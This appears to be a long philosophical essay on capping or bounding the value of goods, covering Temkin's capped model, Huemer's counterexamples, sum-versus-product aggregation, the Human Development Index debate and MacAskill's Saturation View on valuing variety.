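The view that additional people add less and less value has critics too. *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that Hurka's compromise is no better than either the total or the average principle. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) tested two leading theories of this type under plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well off they are. They also required the theories to satisfy a very weak version of the principle that adding people with lives worth living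 doesn't make the world worse. Under these conditions, both theories became almost indistinguishable from the total principle.

Suppose value is average wellbeing times k(1 − e^(−n/k)), where n is the number of people who ever live, in billions, and k is the ceiling on the second factor. Adding a person with below-average wellbeing lowers the average, so value falls unless the second factor grows enough to make up for it. If n is 100 and adding someone with a tenth of the average wellbeing shouldn't make the world worse, k must be at least about 480, which makes the function nearly straight up to n = 100. With k at 480, 560 billion people with a wellbeing of 3 rank above 10 billion with a wellbeing of 100. On the total principle, a little over 333 billion would be enough. In this example, a ceiling that high gives little protection against conclusions that opponents of the total principle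 find repugnant.

### Is more of a good always better?

Da Silva most often hears the objection that more of a good must make an outcome better, which is also the Strong Pareto objection to satiable functions.

The objection has more force against some caps than others. Equality has a natural maximum, since nothing can be more equal than perfectly equal. Whether freedom has one is arguable. Hedden and Muñoz consider the claim that someone can have too much courage, and reply that the valuable thing must then be closeness to the ideal amount, not courage itself. A defender of caps could similarly say that freedom matters only up to the point where people can direct their own lives. A similar limit is much harder to defend for utility, because each extra unit makes somebody better off. Yet utility most needs a cap, because it alone can grow without limit as the population grows.

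Da Silva considers an amendment in which the value of an ideal approaches its cap without reaching it, as the function 1 − e^(−x) approaches 1. He doubts Temkin had this in mind. Temkin's charts don't show such a curve, some of the cases that trouble him would be troubling only if the caps were flat, and he presents the model as new although curves of this kind are familiar. Da Silva still thinks Temkin could accept this as a friendly amendment.

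The amendment answers the objection as stated. Hedden and Muñoz discuss whether two mildly insightful extra lines would improve a novel, and argue that a tiny improvement is still an improvement. The same goes for utility very near its cap. But the amendment guarantees only that each gain has some value, which may be too small to matter when something else is at stake.

### Huemer's equal and unequal worlds

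Huemer uses this weakness in his 2013 discussion of Temkin's book. His first case assumes a single cap on utility and compares two worlds with the same very large population. In world E, everyone has the same low level of wellbeing. In world U, the worst-off have that level and everyone else has more. Because the population is so large, utility is close to its cap in both worlds. World E is also perfectly equal, so the capped model ranks it higher, although moving from E to U would make many people better off and nobody worse off.

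The amendment doesn't prevent extreme trade-offs. Suppose utility contributes 50(1 − e^(−W/10)), where W is total wellbeing, and W is 100 in world E and 10,000 in world U. Utility is then worth 49.998 in E and almost exactly 50 in U. If E's equality is worth even 0.01 more than U's, E ranks higher, despite having a hundredth of the wellbeing.

The standard model can also rank an equal world above U, even if some people are worse off in the equal world and nobody is better off, provided equality has enough weight. But making the better-off people in U happier would eventually reverse that ranking on the standard model, while no amount of extra happiness for them would reverse it on the capped model.

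Hedden and Muñoz apply Strong Pareto to dimensions of value. Ranking E above U doesn't violate their version, because U is worse in terms of equality. Economists more often apply the principle to people, so that an outcome is better if some people are better off and none are worse off. The amended model satisfies Strong Pareto for ideals but not for people.

Da Silva replies that Huemer assumes each ideal has a separate cap, which Temkin's model doesn't explicitly require. This reply doesn't seem to help Da Silva's own version, which gives different caps to different ideals. Lowering the cap on equality isn't enough either, because if equality can add at most 0.001, Huemer can choose a larger population for E, so that utility has less than 0.001 left to gain.

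Separate caps for different levels of wellbeing help. Suppose that low-level lives can add at most 5 in total, middling lives 15 and excellent lives 30. The wellbeing in E then adds no more than 5, however many people live there. If U has vast numbers of people at every level, its wellbeing adds nearly 50. U ranks higher unless equality is worth more than 45. The original problem comes back only when all the lives in both worlds fall within the same level.

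Huemer's second case is an objection to caps like these. In world E*, everyone from U is as well off as the best-off person in U. Utility in E* is worth at most 30, because all the lives are excellent, but U gets close to the caps for low and middling lives as well. Unless equality makes up the difference of about 20, the model ranks U above E*, even though nobody is better off in U and almost everybody is worse off. The problem is that U has three caps to fill and E* has one, not that a curve has become too flat, so curves that approach their caps without reaching them give the same result.

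Da Silva thinks Huemer's interpretation is too restrictive, since a capped model needn't have separate caps for different kinds or levels of utility. If it does, Da Silva's version adds an overall cap on the ideal. Once all the types together reach that cap, further units of any type add no value. With an overall cap of 30, U and E* tie on utility, and equality makes E* better. This is a reasonable fix, though it still implies that raising everybody in U to the highest level adds nothing to the value of utility. If utility only approaches the overall cap, U keeps a small advantage in utility, which equality has to outweigh for E* to be better.

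Another repair would divide each person's wellbeing into bands. The first 30 units of everyone's wellbeing would count towards one cap, the next 30 towards a second, and the rest towards a third. An excellent life would then contribute to all three bands, and E* would fill each band at least as fully as U. The table compares the limits that utility approaches under each method, assuming vast numbers of people at every level in U.

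| How the model limits utility | World E | World U | World E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| one cap of 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| caps of 5, 15 and 30 for low, middling and excellent lives | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| the same caps, with an overall cap of 30 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| caps of 5, 15 and 30 for bands of each person's wellbeing | 5 | 50 | 50 |

Bands of wellbeing have their own drawback in a large population, where the lowest band is almost full and the highest may be almost empty. Taking 30 units from someone who has 30 and giving them to someone who has 60 would then raise the value of utility. The ideal of equality would have to be strong enough to outweigh that gain.

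Huemer also objects that on any capped model, the value of having a child depends on how many people lived in the distant past and how well off they were. Da Silva answers that this worry about impartiality also applies to some uncapped models.

### When utility is almost full

The hardest cases for the model don't depend on an unusual distribution of wellbeing. In an unpublished 2009 paper, Nick Beckstead used examples about freedom to discuss problems for capped models. Temkin cites these cases and grants that they are strongly counterintuitive. Da Silva thinks the most problematic ones arise on any plausible interpretation of the model, including the amended one.

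The same difficulty arises when the ideals are utility and freedom. Suppose that total wellbeing is 10,000, the value function for utility is the same as before, and an optimiser can extend people's freedom very slightly, but only by cutting everyone's wellbeing to a hundredth of what it was. The extra freedom would add 0.003 to overall value, and the cut would reduce the value of utility by about 0.002, so the optimiser would make the cut. If the value of utility instead had a flat cap, reached at a total wellbeing of 100 or less, the cut would not reduce it, and even the smallest gain in freedom would be enough for the optimiser to make it.

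Da Silva mainly proposes that ideals should have different caps, both on how much they can add to an outcome and on how much they can subtract from it. If all the caps were the same, no ideal could have priority, which would be wrong if some ideals matter more. He thinks baseball is a better comparison than gymnastics. A good overall rating of a baseball player combines skills that have different limits, such as hitting home runs, and the number of home runs that counts as outstanding depends on the player's position.

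Giving utility a higher cap would prevent that trade. Suppose utility contributes 5,000(1 − e^(−W/1000)), where W is total wellbeing, and the caps on equality, freedom and achievement stay at 30, 20 and 20. Cutting W from 100 to 1 would then reduce overall value by about 471, far more than any gain in freedom could add. But raising W from 100 to 120 would add about 90, which is more than the other three ideals can contribute together, so a 20 per cent increase in wellbeing would justify giving up all equality, freedom and achievement. And when W reaches 20,000, utility is again so close to its cap that almost any gain in freedom outweighs all further wellbeing.

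Choosing different caps therefore changes where the bad trades occur but doesn't remove them, as we would expect from Cowen's theorem. A cap can be right for a known range of populations and levels of wellbeing, but nobody has found one that works for all populations and levels of wellbeing.

Temkin says that a different model might better capture what the capped model is meant to capture, and that it may in the end be right to replace the capped model. The alternative he mentions is holism, the view that an outcome's value isn't simply the sum of separate scores for its ideals. Da Silva agrees that the capped model may fail, but thinks philosophers need to work out its best version before they reject it.

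## Does it matter whether the goods are added or multiplied?

Temkin's gymnastics judges added up the marks for the four events, but a limit on each mark doesn't oblige anyone to add them. Suppose that pleasure, autonomy, knowledge and friendship each have a score between 0 and 1, and compare two outcomes, with the goods in the usual order:

A = (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.05)
B = (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6)

Adding the scores puts A ahead, 2.75 to 2.4, although A has almost no friendship. Multiplying them puts B ahead, about 0.130 to 0.036. B also wins if only the lowest score counts, 0.6 to 0.05. The value functions and their upper bounds are the same in all three comparisons.

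The bounds restrict trade-offs more in a product than in a sum. If no score can exceed 1, the product can't exceed the lowest score, so an outcome like A, with friendship at 0.05, has a product of at most 0.05 however good the rest of it is. That is always lower than B's product. Without the bounds, a pleasure score of 3.3 would lift A above B.

### From the sum to the minimum

All three rules belong to one family, which mathematicians call power means. For n scores and a chosen number r, the combined score is

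((v₁^r + v₂^r + … + vₙ^r)/n)^(1/r).

At r = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. At r = 0 the formula is undefined, but it has a limit as r approaches 0. When r is tiny, v^r is close to 1 + r ln v, so the bracketed part is close to 1 plus r times the average logarithm. Raising that to the power 1/r gives, in the limit, e to the power of the average logarithm. This is the geometric mean, or nth root of the product, which ranks outcomes as the product does. As r falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the lowest score.

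| r | A | B | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| ½ | 0.59 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.44 | 0.6 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0 |
| −5 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0 |
| minus infinity (minimum) | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 |

A and B tie when r is about 0.545, so a rule much milder than multiplication is enough to put B ahead.

The number r determines how much extra weight a scarce good gets. A small gain in a good that scores v₁ is worth (v₂/v₁)^(1−r) times an equal gain in a good that scores v₂. In A, pleasure's score is 18 times friendship's. A small gain in friendship's score is therefore worth the same as an equal gain in pleasure's at r = 1, about 4 times as much at r = ½, 18 times as much at r = 0, and 324 times as much at r = −1.

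A stricter combining rule can produce balance when the value functions flatten too late to provide it. The function 1 − e^(−x/1000) is bounded and strictly concave, yet the optimiser that added four of these functions spent its whole budget of 100 on pleasure. If it multiplies them, it chooses about (24.9, 12.5, 12.5, 6.3). At r = ½ it chooses about (43, 11.3, 11.3, 2.9), and if it maximises the smallest of the four values, it makes 11.1 units of each good. Multiplying four linear functions gives nearly the same plan as multiplying these bounded ones, so at this budget the balance comes almost entirely from the combining rule.

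### What the stricter rules cost

A product is zero if any one good is absent, so it gives a world without friendship the same rank as a world with nothing, as a sum of logarithms does. If friendship became impossible, every plan would score zero, and an optimiser would have no reason to preserve the other three goods. The same would happen if the list included a good that no feasible world contains. Multiplication also requires scores that are never negative, since the product of two negative scores is positive.

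If the goods are added, dropping one to zero could raise the total if the others had enough left to gain. If they are multiplied and all start above zero, dropping one to zero can't raise the total, but the total can still rise despite a deep cut to one good. Suppose all four goods stand at 0.2 and friendship is cut. Gains in the other three can multiply the product by up to 125, so it could still rise if friendship fell to just above 0.0016. If all four stand at 0.9, those gains can multiply the product by at most about 1.37, so friendship can't fall below about 0.66 without lowering the product.

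A value function can penalise imbalance without reducing total value to zero when one good is absent. Any r between 0 and 1 does this, as the last column of the table shows for r = ½. Keeney's multiplicative form is another way to do it. With two goods that each score 0.3 alone, it gives 0.3u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.4u₁u₂, where u₁ and u₂ run from 0 to 1. Half of each good then scores 0.4, while all of one good and none of the other scores 0.3. The mixture therefore ranks higher, but the one-sided world still ranks above an empty one.

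The minimum has a different fault: it ignores every good but the worst. It ranks (1, 1, 1, 0.6) level with B, although the first has more of three goods and no less of the fourth. Breaking ties by the second-lowest score, then the third, would fix that, but not the comparison between A and a world with 0.06 of every good. The minimum ranks that world above A, 0.06 to 0.05, so an optimiser would give up more than nine tenths of A's pleasure, autonomy and knowledge for a hundredth of a point of friendship. This trade-off is as extreme as any the linear sum produced, but in the opposite direction. The product ranks A far higher, 0.036 to 0.000013.

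### Different rules or different scales?

A product ranks riskless outcomes in the same order as a sum of logarithms. Other power means also have equivalent sums. For example, the power mean with r = ½ gives the same ranking as a sum of square roots. Someone might therefore doubt that there is a real choice between adding and multiplying.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes a similar view in *Is value additive?*, arguing that the real requirement is separability between the components of value. If swapping one component for another improves one outcome, the same swap should improve every outcome. This is close to the strong form of preferential independence, and it too allows value to be a sum. The components can also be combined by another operation, but then the scale used to measure each one has to change.

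Opponents of addition usually point to goods that interact. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, cites G. E. Moore's warning against assuming that a whole is worth the sum of its parts, and offers everyday parallels, such as a team of mediocre footballers who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant players who don't work together. Schwarz considers an example attributed to Kant, in which happiness is good when a virtuous person has it but not when a vicious person does. He replies that the list of goods left out getting what one deserves. Once that good is included, it explains the difference, and the values add.

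By the same method, someone who thinks pleasure is worth little without autonomy could list "pleasure in an autonomous life" as a good of its own. Value is still a sum, but a cap on autonomous pleasure restricts an optimiser differently from a cap on pleasure. The interaction between pleasure and autonomy therefore still has to be dealt with when choosing which goods to list. Schwarz accepts that in the last resort the whole outcome could count as a single good. The claim that value is additive would then be trivial, and there would be no separate goods to cap.

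The product and the minimum also violate Schwarz's condition at their extremes. Under the product, more pleasure improves an outcome unless another good is at zero. Under the minimum, it does so only if pleasure is the scarcest good.

The rules can give different verdicts on gambles even where their rankings agree. Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of its score and can choose either B for certain or a gamble with an even chance of (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) or (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.001).

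| Score | B | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| product | 0.130 | 0.328 | gamble |
| geometric mean | 0.6 | 0.532 | B |
| sum of logarithms | −2.04 | −3.82 | B |

These three scores give the same ranking of any two certain outcomes with positive scores. They give different results here because they assign different sizes to the same differences. The near-loss of friendship lowers the product from 0.656 to almost zero, and the product can't fall below zero. The loss has no limit on the logarithmic scale. If the bad outcome had no friendship at all, the gamble would score minus infinity on that scale however small the chance of that outcome, and the agent would give up almost all of every good to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. If every available plan carried some such risk, all of them would score minus infinity and the agent couldn't rank them.

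The product has its own weakness under risk, because its expected value is higher when the goods are high or low together. If two goods can each score 0.9 or 0.1, an even chance of both being high or both being low has an expected product of 0.41, while a guarantee that exactly one will be high has a product of 0.09. Any sum ranks the two options equally, as before. The product is a strange way to represent a concern for balance, because it ranks the option that risks leaving the agent with little of either good higher.

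### Five factors, drawn at random

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that very good futures are rarer than they seem, because the value of the future may depend on several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, that multiply together. A future of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal, and so could a future of many kinds of happy engineered drones.

Their toy model draws each factor at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and multiplies the results. Each factor averages ½, so the expected product of five factors is (½)⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th centile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th centile, which they treat as the best feasible future, scores about 0.48. A future that does fairly well on everything is therefore far below the best.

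To show how much of this comes from the factors and how much from multiplying them, the table compares three ways of combining the same five random factors. For each, it gives the share of futures that score at least half as much as the future at the 99.9th centile.

| Combined score | 99.9th centile | Futures that reach half of it |
|---|---|---|
| average | 0.87 | 69% |
| geometric mean | 0.86 | 41% |
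| product | 0.48 | 1.5% |

The second and third rows rank all the futures in the same order and differ only in what "half as good" means. Moorhouse and MacAskill define that phrase using gambles. The best future is more than twice as good as another if an even chance of the best future or extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. So the rarity of very good futures in their model depends on attitudes to risk as well as on a belief that the goods are complementary. Someone who holds that belief but would refuse most of those gambles might be better described by the geometric mean, on which a large minority of the futures are at least half as good as the best one.

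The result also depends on the factors being independent. If a single random draw set all five, the expected product would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03, and about 13 per cent of futures would reach half the 99.9th-centile score. A civilisation wise enough to get autonomy right may well be more likely to get diversity right. The factors are random because the model concerns futures that nobody is seriously steering towards the best outcome. An optimiser that multiplied the five scores, by contrast, would try to raise all of them.

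Moorhouse and MacAskill support the multiplicative picture with the example of a person whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. This person's wellbeing might be closer to that of an average life than to the best lives. Many readers will agree, but depression also spoils friendships, work and pleasure, and a life in which all of those had suffered would get a low score under addition too. The example favours multiplication only if the other goods stay high.

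### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had to choose how to combine health, education and income in its Human Development Index, which has ranked countries since 1990. Each component has a lower and an upper goalpost, and a country's score on each component is how far it has got from the lower to the upper. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), the goalposts are 20 and 85 years for life expectancy and $100 and $75,000 for national income per person, adjusted for price differences. UNDP uses the logarithm of income, on the grounds that each extra dollar does less to expand what people can do. Income above $75,000 adds nothing to the score. Nine countries, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore, were above that cap in 2023.

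The index is the cube root of the product of the three scores. Within education, however, UNDP takes a plain average of two measures, the schooling children can expect and the schooling adults have had. It wants progress in one to be able to make up fully for a shortage of the other, because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get every child into school. Benin's health score is 0.628, its two education scores average 0.396, and its income score is 0.550. The cube root of their product is 0.515 and their plain average is 0.525, so the choice of rule hardly changes Benin's index.

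Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, defended the change to the geometric mean. He argued that a country that has just been through a health crisis, such as an HIV epidemic, should put more emphasis on health than before, and that an arithmetic mean doesn't allow for this.

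In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), the World Bank economist Martin Ravallion calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's index constant under the new formula if its life expectancy fell by one year. This price of a year of life was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest figure was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income differed by a factor of only 460. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents a person and shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore raise its index. Switching to the geometric mean had lowered the price of a year in all but eight of 169 countries.

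The reason is easy to see from the formula. If L is life expectancy, Y is income per person, and L₀ and Y₀ are the lower goalposts, then holding the product constant gives

price of a year = Y × ln(Y/Y₀) / (L − L₀).

The upper goalposts cancel out. As income approaches its lower goalpost, the logarithm approaches zero, and so does the price of a year of life. In 2010 that goalpost was $163, according to a teaching handout from The English School, and Zimbabwe's income was just above it. Averaging the three scores instead of multiplying them would make the price a fixed share of income, about 10 per cent with the present goalposts.

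For a country with an income of $175 and a life expectancy of 47, the geometric mean implies that a year of life is worth about $0.46 if the lower income goalpost is $163, and about $3.63 if it is $100, as it is now. With the present goalposts, the arithmetic mean implies a value of about $18. For Benin, where income is well above the lower goalpost, the geometric mean gives $339 and the arithmetic mean $388.

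Multiplying gives the most weight to whichever good is closest to zero. That was welcome when the good was friendship, but here it is income, and under the formula a few more cents can justify shorter lives. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion's 2012 journal article, also found that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns. In Benin, where education is the lowest of the three scores, an additional year of schooling for the average adult now counts the same as 3.4 years of life expectancy, compared with 2.2 years if the scores were averaged instead of multiplied.

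The cap on income has the opposite effect at high incomes. Above $75,000, no increase in income can offset even the smallest fall in life expectancy, and a country could give up all its income over that amount for one extra day of life expectancy without lowering its index.

Rodríguez replied that the critics had misread the numbers. He said the index measures capabilities, the conditions people have for building a meaningful life, not utility or social welfare. Income adds almost nothing to capabilities in rich countries, he argued, so its contribution in poor countries looks enormous by comparison, and we can't infer from the ratio what a year of life is worth in itself. He added that the new formula had lowered Africa's index only from 64.1 to 62.3 per cent of the world average.

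Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, thought this inconsistent. Rodríguez had defended the geometric mean because it limits how far one component can replace another, and a limit on replacement is a claim about trade-offs. Ravallion seems right. An optimiser told to maximise the index would make the 52-cent trade, even though it is reasonable to say that the index was meant for comparing countries and never as a guide to selling years of life.

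Ravallion agreed that a plain average allows too much replacement, and recommended an index devised by Satya Chakravarty. It raises each component score to a power between 0 and 1 before averaging, so it falls between the sum and the product in the family above. Rodríguez objected that Ravallion had also dropped the logarithm applied to income without giving an ethical reason.

UNDP kept the geometric mean and has had to work around zeros. A second version of the index adjusts each component for inequality with a geometric mean across people, which would be zero if even one adult had never been to school. UNDP therefore adds one year of schooling to every adult's record before measuring inequality.

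Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have clearly more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but rank countries less sensibly. He traced each fault to particular axioms behind the two methods and showed how to construct an index without either fault.

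## What counts as one good, and over whom is it counted?

The effect of any limit on a good depends on what counts as one good and whose share of it the limit applies to. UNDP had to decide both for the Human Development Index, separately from whether to add or multiply its components. It treats its two measures of schooling as one component. If it had entered them separately in the geometric mean, education would make up half of the index instead of a third. UNDP also applies the income cap to a country's average, so a billionaire's extra income still raises the index as long as the average stays below the cap. A cap on each person's income would have excluded that extra income.

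### Splitting and merging goods

In the example with four goods, each worth 1 − e^(−x/10), pleasure gets about a fifth of a budget of 100 and friendship about a quarter. Now suppose we count pleasure as a thousand goods, such as the pleasures of music, jokes and warm baths, each with its own bound of 1. The optimiser gives each pleasure a tenth of a unit, where its curve is still almost straight, and gives the other three goods nothing. Autonomy and knowledge get nothing until the budget passes about 6,900, and friendship gets nothing until it passes about 13,900. When pleasure had a single bound, friendship started to receive a share once the budget passed 41.6.

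Logarithmic value functions are just as sensitive to how goods are counted. An optimiser that uses them spends the same amount on every good, so splitting pleasure into a thousand goods cuts friendship's share from a quarter to one part in 1,003. Merging goods has a similar effect. If someone counts all four goods as one, called wellbeing, the single limit applies to the total, and the optimiser makes only pleasure again. Huemer's second case against Temkin also depended on counting, since the unequal world had three caps to fill and the better world had only one.

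A partial remedy is to split the limit along with the good. If each of the thousand pleasures is worth (1 − e^(−100x))/1000, their combined limit is 1. Spreading 20 units evenly over them gives exactly the same value as 20 units of undivided pleasure did. Splitting pleasure then makes the optimiser vary its pleasures without taking anything from friendship. But someone has to decide how to separate the kinds of pleasure and how much of the limit each kind gets.

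### Moments, lives and worlds

Even if everyone agrees on what pleasure is, the x in f(x) could be the pleasure in a moment, in a life or in the whole world. In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) notes that adding up the square roots of the wellbeing in each moment would make it better to spread a fixed amount of wellbeing over a longer time. He would rather evaluate a life as a whole. In his example, a twenty-five-year-old should prefer dying at 75 to an even chance of living to 125 or dying at once, which suggests that the second fifty years are worth less than the first. But he thinks that for someone due to die in a year, twenty more years could be worth more than twenty times as much as one, because that is long enough to raise a family.

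Limiting a good's value within each life gives an optimiser a reason to create more lives. Suppose that creating a person takes 1 unit of resources, that each further unit gives them a unit of pleasure, and that x units of pleasure in one life are worth 1 − e^(−x/10). An optimiser that adds these values across people gives each person about 4.2 units of pleasure, worth about a third of the upper bound of 1, and creates as many such people as its resources allow. If creating a person takes only 0.01 units, each gets 0.44 units of pleasure, worth 4 per cent of the bound. Total value can still grow without limit as lives are added, and the fewer resources it takes to create a life, the less pleasure each one contains.

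A limit on the world's total pleasure removes that incentive, but it makes the value of one person's pleasure depend on how much others have. If the same function is applied to the total, 10 units of pleasure add 0.63 to the value of an empty world. If other people already have 100 units, the same 10 units add only about 0.00003, although they feel the same to the person who enjoys them. A limit on the total also gives no reason to spread pleasure between people, since 20 units in one life count the same as one unit in each of 20 lives.

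Variable-value views, which Hurka proposed in 1983 and Ng explored in 1989, instead limit how much the number of lives counts. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, test a version that multiplies average wellbeing by n^α, where n is the number of people who ever live and α is between 0 and 1. They suppose that people will on average be three times as well off as a professor in a rich country today, so adding one person as well off as that professor lowers the average. For this addition not to make the world worse, α must be at least 0.67. With α at 0.67, about 32 million people with a wellbeing of 0.1 rank above 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 100. On the total principle, a little over a million would be enough. This version has no ceiling, but the bounded version in the earlier example came almost as close to the total principle.

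### The monoculture problem

On variable-value views and the total principle, whether people are alike makes no difference to how good a world is. MacAskill thinks it should, and in April 2026 he published a draft of a theory that takes likeness into account, developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds with the same vast population. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, hardly any two lives are much alike, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

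MacAskill finds Variety better than Homogeneity, but two common principles together imply the opposite. If everyone in Variety were raised to the wellbeing of the best-off person, some people would gain and nobody would lose, so the resulting world would be better by the Pareto principle for people. Everyone in it would have the same wellbeing as in Homogeneity. By the second principle, Anonymity, two worlds with the same number of people at each level of wellbeing are equally good, so Homogeneity is also better than Variety.

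So far, attempts to impose uniformity have tended to make people worse off, so nobody has had to choose between wellbeing and variety. If digital minds are possible, that could change, because a civilisation could search for the mind that produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources and run exact copies of it. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. It is another corner solution, in which all resources go to one kind of life rather than to one good. Limiting each good separately within a life would make the copied life more balanced, but it wouldn't prevent the copying.

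MacAskill gives several reasons for valuing variety for its own sake. He imagines a world that consists of endless repetitions of one moment. A different moment, of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has yet experienced, never happens there because it is very slightly worse than the repeated one. He thinks this would be a tremendous loss. He also thinks that most people, given an enormously long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. Those who evaluate a world as if one person had to live every life in it should then want variety across lives too. Finally, the first instance of something often seems special. Michelangelo's David is worth more than its replicas, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth.

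A sceptic can explain these reactions without giving variety any value of its own. Variety helps people explore and learn, and it is a sensible hedge for anyone unsure what is valuable. MacAskill accepts both points, but Homogeneity still seems worse to him. One commenter on his Effective Altruism Forum post thinks he is counting variety twice, because the stated levels of wellbeing already include any harm that sameness does to people, and readers can't really imagine a life without boredom. Another doubts that something happening for the first time has any intrinsic value, and wouldn't care if a polar bear walked a route that no bear had walked before, with no effect on anyone's wellbeing.

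Memory also affects the choice within a life. A reader of MacAskill's follow-up on LessWrong imagines choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either, and would take the better one, presumably every time. This weakens the analogy, because people who choose a varied life usually expect to remember it, whereas copies in a monoculture don't remember each other's lives.

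Friendship may explain part of the intuition. A commenter at Forethought points out that if everyone is a copy of one person from Variety, that person's friends don't exist, so the copies are deceived about their friendships. On an objective list theory, they would be much worse off. It might then be best to copy a whole community. A reader of MacAskill's May 2026 replies found endless copies of an improved Earth much less troubling than endless copies of one happy person. But anyone moved by the missing wonderful moment will still feel that the copied Earths lack something.

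The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a more basic objection, that a move from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody worse off and benefits nobody. *The Reified Referent*, another critique from 2026, similarly holds that a world can't improve unless some individual gains. MacAskill answers that this principle would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people. He adds that the same objection would apply within one life, because some moments of a varied life are less good than they could be. Chappell had argued in 2011 that the total principle isn't really person-centred either. It implies that not creating a vast happy population is a failure, even though the people who would have lived don't exist to be harmed by it. These replies show that Thornley's principle has unwelcome implications if it is held without exceptions, but the move to Variety would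 still make a person in Homogeneity worse off.

### How the Saturation View works

The Saturation View uses similarity instead of a fixed list of goods. MacAskill prefers to apply the view to experiences, though it could also apply to whole lives. An experience's type covers qualities such as whether it is joyful or awed, visual or auditory, simple or complex, but not how much wellbeing it contains. Similar types lie close together on a map, and each region of the map has a size.

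Each good experience adds *intensity*, in proportion to its wellbeing, at its own point on the map and at nearby points, but none beyond a limited distance, its reach. A concave, bounded function φ then turns the total intensity at each point into value. If the map has finitely many regions, the overall value of the good experiences is

C₁φ(I₁) + C₂φ(I₂) + … + Cₙφ(Iₙ),

where I is the intensity in a region and C is the most that the region can contribute. (The full theory uses an integral, and it treats bad experiences separately.) The limits C add up to a finite total. If someone divides a region in two, its limit is divided as well, so finer distinctions don't create extra value, as they did for the thousand pleasures.

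MacAskill illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are types of experience with substantial wellbeing, and the centre is the only type with barely any, less than 0.01 per unit. An outer type spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. The centre type affects only its own cell. Each cell's value is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 as x increases.

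Suppose all the wellbeing in a world, W, belongs to the type in the middle of one side. It reaches six cells, each with an intensity of W/6, so overall value is

6 × (W/6)/(W/6 + 1) = 6W/(W + 6),

which stays below 6 however large W becomes. A corner type reaches only four cells and stays below 4. If the wellbeing is divided equally among all eight outer types, it reaches all nine cells, and overall value can approach 9.

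| Total wellbeing | All in one type | Shared among eight types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |

Variety hardly matters when there is little wellbeing of any type, because φ is nearly linear near zero, but it matters enormously in large worlds. The model prevents a monoculture by making another trade-off extreme. About 20 units of wellbeing shared among the eight types score more than 6, so they outrank any amount in a single type.

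A commenter at Forethought describes such a trade-off. If nobody had ever eaten an M&M or anything like it, giving one person an M&M could do more good than giving any number of people lives of perfect bliss, provided that enough such lives already existed. The arithmetic supports this. If the intensity in the region for bliss is already a million, no further amount of bliss can add more than about 0.000001 to total value. A tiny pleasure that adds an intensity of 0.001 to an empty region of the same size adds about 0.001 to total value. Temkin's model has the same problem when its ideal of utility is nearly full, but here the problem can arise in every region. MacAskill accepts that no fixed benefit near the ceiling, however large, is always enough to outweigh a given small loss. He maintains that a large enough benefit is guaranteed to outweigh the loss only if it falls in a region that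 still has room.

On MacAskill's account, a second copy of a life adds almost as much value as the first, and so does a near-copy that differs only in the colour of a background object. He contrasts this with a theory on which exact copies add nothing but near-copies add their full value. On that theory, the best future would be full of lives that differ only trivially.

If lives were the basic units, it could still be better to help someone with a very unusual life than someone worse off whose life resembled many others, even if the unusual person gained less. This is one of MacAskill's main reasons for preferring to count experiences instead. Another commenter worried that if many people had medium-good lives, it would be better to give extra resources to one tycoon than to share them out. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but only if the tycoon's life becomes different in kind, not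 merely better. If variety stays the same, greater inequality is never an improvement.

The map itself is harder to defend. Chappell's earlier diversity principle, that things count for less when they are less distinct, also depends on which differences matter. He thought that differences in lifestyle and fundamental goals mattered more than differences in hair colour, but he didn't work out the details. A Forethought reader imagines one superb life that includes friendship, art, scholarship and athletics. If the regions are broad, that one life may cover most of the map, and copying it for ever may be nearly ideal. If they are very fine, an ascetic who makes only one kind of painting adds something new, and so does every other variation.

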